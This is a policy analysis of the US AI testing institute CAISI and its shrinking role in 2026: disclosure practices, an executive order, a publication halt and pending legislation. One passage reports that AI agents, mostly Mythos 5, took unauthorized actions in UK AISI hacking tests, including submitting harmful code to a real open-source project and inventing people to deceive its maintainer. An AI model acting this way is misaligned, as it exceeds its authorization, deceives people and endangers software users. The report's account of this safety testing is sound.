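Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a statement about its agreement. Its safety page says that it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate," which commits it to very little. The company also disclosed little about outside testing before the agreement. When Fortune (2025) asked Google in April 2025 whether the American or British institute had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson did not address the question, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. When Google later released Gemini 3, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained on his blog, thezvi, that the company had not named its outside testers. Readers could not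 tell whether a government institute was among them.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, would be a natural place to describe CAISI's work. xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) on April 7, four weeks before its agreement with CAISI. The company wrote that outside evaluators tested an early version's refusals and looked for deception and scheming, but it did not name the evaluators or give their results. Because the card predates the agreement, it is weak evidence of how xAI will report on CAISI's testing.

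OpenAI gave much more detail about private testers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security firm, had Astra attempt 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor solved 34, but Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. For biology, OpenAI published scores from SecureBio, a nonprofit that also supplies tests to CAISI, and said which versions of the model SecureBio had used. OpenAI's shorter summary of the card, *Safety overview* (2026), mentions external jailbreak testing but does not name CAISI or any other tester.

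In 2024 the best model solved fewer than half of a set of competition puzzles. In 2026 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, within two days of work, turned them into a working attack on the official release. CAISI's published results for o1 and Sonnet are therefore a useful record of its methods but not a guide to what its testers are likely to see now.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated on July 23, 2026, lists CAISI, UK AISI and the nonprofit METR among the independent organizations that have tested the company's models. The page does not specify which organization tested which models, when they did so, or what they found.

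The example of Irregular and SecureBio suggests that confidentiality need not prevent all disclosure. A developer can publish a tester's name, the model version it received and a few overall scores without revealing how to break into a system. Government testing may involve classified questions that private testing does not, but this cannot explain why a company would withhold even how long CAISI had access. The agreements may forbid such statements, or the companies may see no benefit in making them.

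### Mythos 5.1 and the British partner

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to test before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. People familiar with the matter said the decision caused concern within the British government. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

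Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organizations, all of them American at the time of Ticong's report. American export controls may not explain this. They had closed the previous models to all foreign nationals, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, but Ticong pointed out that UK AISI tested Mythos 5 despite the restrictions.

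A recent incident may better explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 back. Weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that AI agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs of its hacking tests, and 17 of the 19 actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project, then invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real harm. UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls, but it has not said whether it kept Mythos 5.1 back for the same reason.

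UK AISI therefore could not check before release whether the new model behaved better. In Anthropic's own simulations, the new model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but the company warned that the test does not predict real-world behavior.

The case exposes a weakness in the joint testing that began in 2024. Even when the two institutes agree to cooperate, each needs the developer's consent to get an unreleased model, and a developer can give access to only one of them. Ticong does not say whether CAISI tested Mythos 5.1. UK AISI and CAISI still cooperate. They jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed leading American models in hacking, but they did not need an American company's permission for that test.

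The public would also learn less if Britain lost access. UK AISI itself disclosed the Mythos 5 incident, whereas the White House has reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

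## Who directs the testing and who sees the results

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave part of the government's AI testing to other agencies. The White House reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, and news of this instruction came out on June 9.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about hacking, and much of it concerns defending government networks, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Section 3 deals with testing. Press accounts differ on who is in charge of the testing, but the text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three agencies in the lead: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government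 networks. Trump gave them 60 days to complete two tasks.

They were to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well AI models can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." They were also to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. A developer that takes part can do the following:

1. While a model is still in development, ask the government whether it passes the threshold.
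2. If it does, give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. Help the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to other trusted partners, though Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes them as a period before "wider release." The public may have to wait longer, because Trump set no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public gets it. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

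NIST has only a small part in this. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director, but they do not have to take the advice. BGR found that the May draft did not include Commerce among those consulted, so this requirement was added late. The order does not mention CAISI. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) overstates NIST's role by listing it among the agencies that would build the benchmark.

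The NSA director has the final say on "such a determination" after consulting several officials, none of them from Commerce. The phrase most naturally refers to the threshold, but Washington Technology took it to cover which models pass it, and Senator Budd took it to cover when the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers. If Budd is right, an intelligence agency controls some of the feedback that CAISI's partners have come to expect.

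Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license or approval for new models, but this does not limit what officials can do under other laws. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The department did not fully lift the restrictions until June 30.

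### One model, two kinds of test

The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, so the voluntary framework would not apply to it. CAISI's agreements are therefore still the main known route for testing unreleased models for biological and chemical dangers. They also apply to models that no one expects to pass the cyber threshold.

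The two routes overlap on hacking. CAISI was already measuring models' hacking ability, and the NSA already took part in its testing through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to Gizmodo, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Putting the NSA in charge of classified hacking tests has some merit, since it knows more about real attacks than a standards agency does. But CAISI's agreements also allow classified testing, so a lack of legal access to the models is very unlikely to have been the reason for a separate process.

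The order does not cancel the agreements. A developer may now have to give the same model to both CAISI and the agencies that run the benchmark, and answer similar questions twice. The order lets those agencies coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate," so they could instead ask CAISI to do some of the work. The framework might specify which arrangement applies, but the White House has kept it secret.

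Officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4, three days after the deadline. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with selected companies. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10, and it seems not to have been released since.

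In September, advocacy groups called for the framework to be published in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a letter from Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. They argued that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews of frontier models, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules. The secrecy is hard to justify in full. A published test loses much of its value, but the government could explain who does the testing, what a company may refuse and how it can contest a result without revealing the test questions.

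The five senators had asked for much of this on August 3. They wanted to know which officials judge a model's risks, what role CAISI has relative to the NSA, and how a company can appeal. They also argued that if Washington can switch off an American model without notice, customers will hedge by adopting Chinese ones.

### The halt on publication

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that CAISI was told to stop publishing. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, a White House official, was among those who gave the instruction. They were worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing its findings within the government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

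The security reason is somewhat persuasive for American models, because a criminal could use a report that a certain model is unusually good at finding software flaws and that a certain kind of jailbreak gets past its safeguards. But CAISI was publishing little of that kind, and the detailed public reports on American models dated from 2024. CAISI may have been about to publish something on Mythos or another new model, but no such report has come to light.

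Most of what CAISI did publish concerned Chinese models, for which the reason to withhold results is weaker. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026, a month before the order. It needed no agreement to test these models because their weights are open. Attackers could also download the models and experiment on them, so they would lose little if CAISI withheld its results, and less than an American business deciding whether to build on the models.

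Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26. He said CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported the administration's cybersecurity efforts and praised the NSA's expertise, but he wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible." The title of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), omits that qualification.

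Representative Khanna, a California Democrat, made a more specific complaint in his August 13 letter, which Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP posted, citing reporting that CAISI had stopped including findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. In its own Action Plan, the administration had directed CAISI to study these issues and publish the results "as appropriate." Security cannot easily explain the omission, since knowing that a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points does not help anyone carry out an attack.

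CAISI published at least once after the June instruction, when its preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI appeared on NIST's website in July. The two institutes reported that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. So officials either made an exception or applied the halt less strictly to Chinese models. UK AISI's involvement may have mattered, because the White House cannot stop the British institute from publishing its own results.

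The pause appears to have continued despite one exception. On November 8, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and there has been no sign of a change since. Officials had reportedly called for a pause while the government carried out the order. The order's 60 days ended on August 1 and the framework was finished that month, so the pause has continued past the most obvious date for ending it.

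### Three heads in four months

In April 2026, the administration removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days after he took charge. Burns is an AI researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward the company. That motive is plausible but not established. The administration had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose."

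Chris Fall took over and left in July after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) and the Associated Press both call his departure a resignation. Khanna wrote in the body of his letter that Fall "resigned," but in his questions to Lutnick he cited public reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. The accounts may not conflict, since an official can resign because his superiors want him gone, but neither Fall nor the White House appears to have publicly clarified whether he was forced out.

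NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting director of CAISI. Khanna noted reports that a nomination was several weeks away, but Raman still held both jobs in November. A part-time head has less time to defend a small unit when the NSA and the Treasury are competing for its work.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget according to the Associated Press, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. OpenAI called for the government to strengthen CAISI in early June, shortly before the publication halt became known. Companies rarely ask for more funding for the agency that tests them, but OpenAI may well prefer one capable federal tester to several agencies with overlapping demands.

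### Reporting to the White House

In its November story, the Associated Press also wrote that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not identify. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. This presumably means that CAISI formally remains part of NIST while its staff also answer to the White House. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI and instead pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force.

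Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It started work later that month on a 120-day schedule and told AI developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

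Little remains of Lutnick's promise that CAISI would be the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. A company whose new model is very good at hacking can still take it to CAISI, and all five partners reportedly did so with their latest models in June. But the company needs the NSA's benchmark to learn whether the model is "covered," and it chooses trusted partners with the government under a framework that the White House controls. If an agent escapes during a test, the company must consider the Force's demand for incident reports. If officials want to restrict the model, the company may end up negotiating with the Commerce Department over export controls, as Anthropic did for 18 days. CAISI is probably still the main point of contact for biology and chemistry, but it is no longer the main one for cyber abilities, which worried the administration most in 2026.

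The same confusion is the best argument for White House involvement. CAISI cannot order the NSA to share a benchmark or tell the Treasury to accept its test results, but a White House office can settle such disputes. Some people also told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The funding argument is weaker, since Congress decides the budget. Prominence matters more, because a warning about a dangerous model does little good if it only reaches an acting director who also runs another agency.

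Critics fear that the White House could politicize the testing and that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. An administration in a dispute with one developer could also make that company's results look worse than they are, or act on a minor flaw that it would overlook in a competitor's model. The senators' letter describes the official reason for the restrictions on Anthropic as a national security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding." The letter's account does not prove bad faith, and no one has shown publicly that the White House changed any of CAISI's findings.

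However, the halt on publication makes such interference much harder to detect. When CAISI and UK AISI publish scores and methods, other testers can compare them with their own. If CAISI sends an unpublished report to a White House office, only the developer and a few officials could notice a change to it, and the developer would have no reason to complain about a change that favored it. White House coordination would be easier to defend if CAISI could publish at least a summary of its results without political approval.

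### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The accord that six companies signed with Trump on September 29 relies on the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

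This does not change CAISI's agreements, but it adds private auditors who may ask for much the same access. The auditors could review a company's procedures year-round, which CAISI has neither the staff nor a clear mandate to do. But they would depend on the company for their fees, and they might not have the secret information that government testers can use. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

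Congress is considering larger changes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organizations to do the testing, so CAISI could end up with a smaller role in testing than it has now, even as the government gained power over releases.

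The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would strengthen CAISI the most. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release and before internal use. Currently, only a company's own care protects the public when it uses a model internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. CAISI, which now tests models with developers' consent, would become one of the most powerful technology regulators in the world and would need much more than $10 million a year.

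None of the three bills has become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may improve the bills' chances, but Trump could veto them. If the SAFE AI Act passed now, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, CAISI would depend largely on the voluntary agreements.
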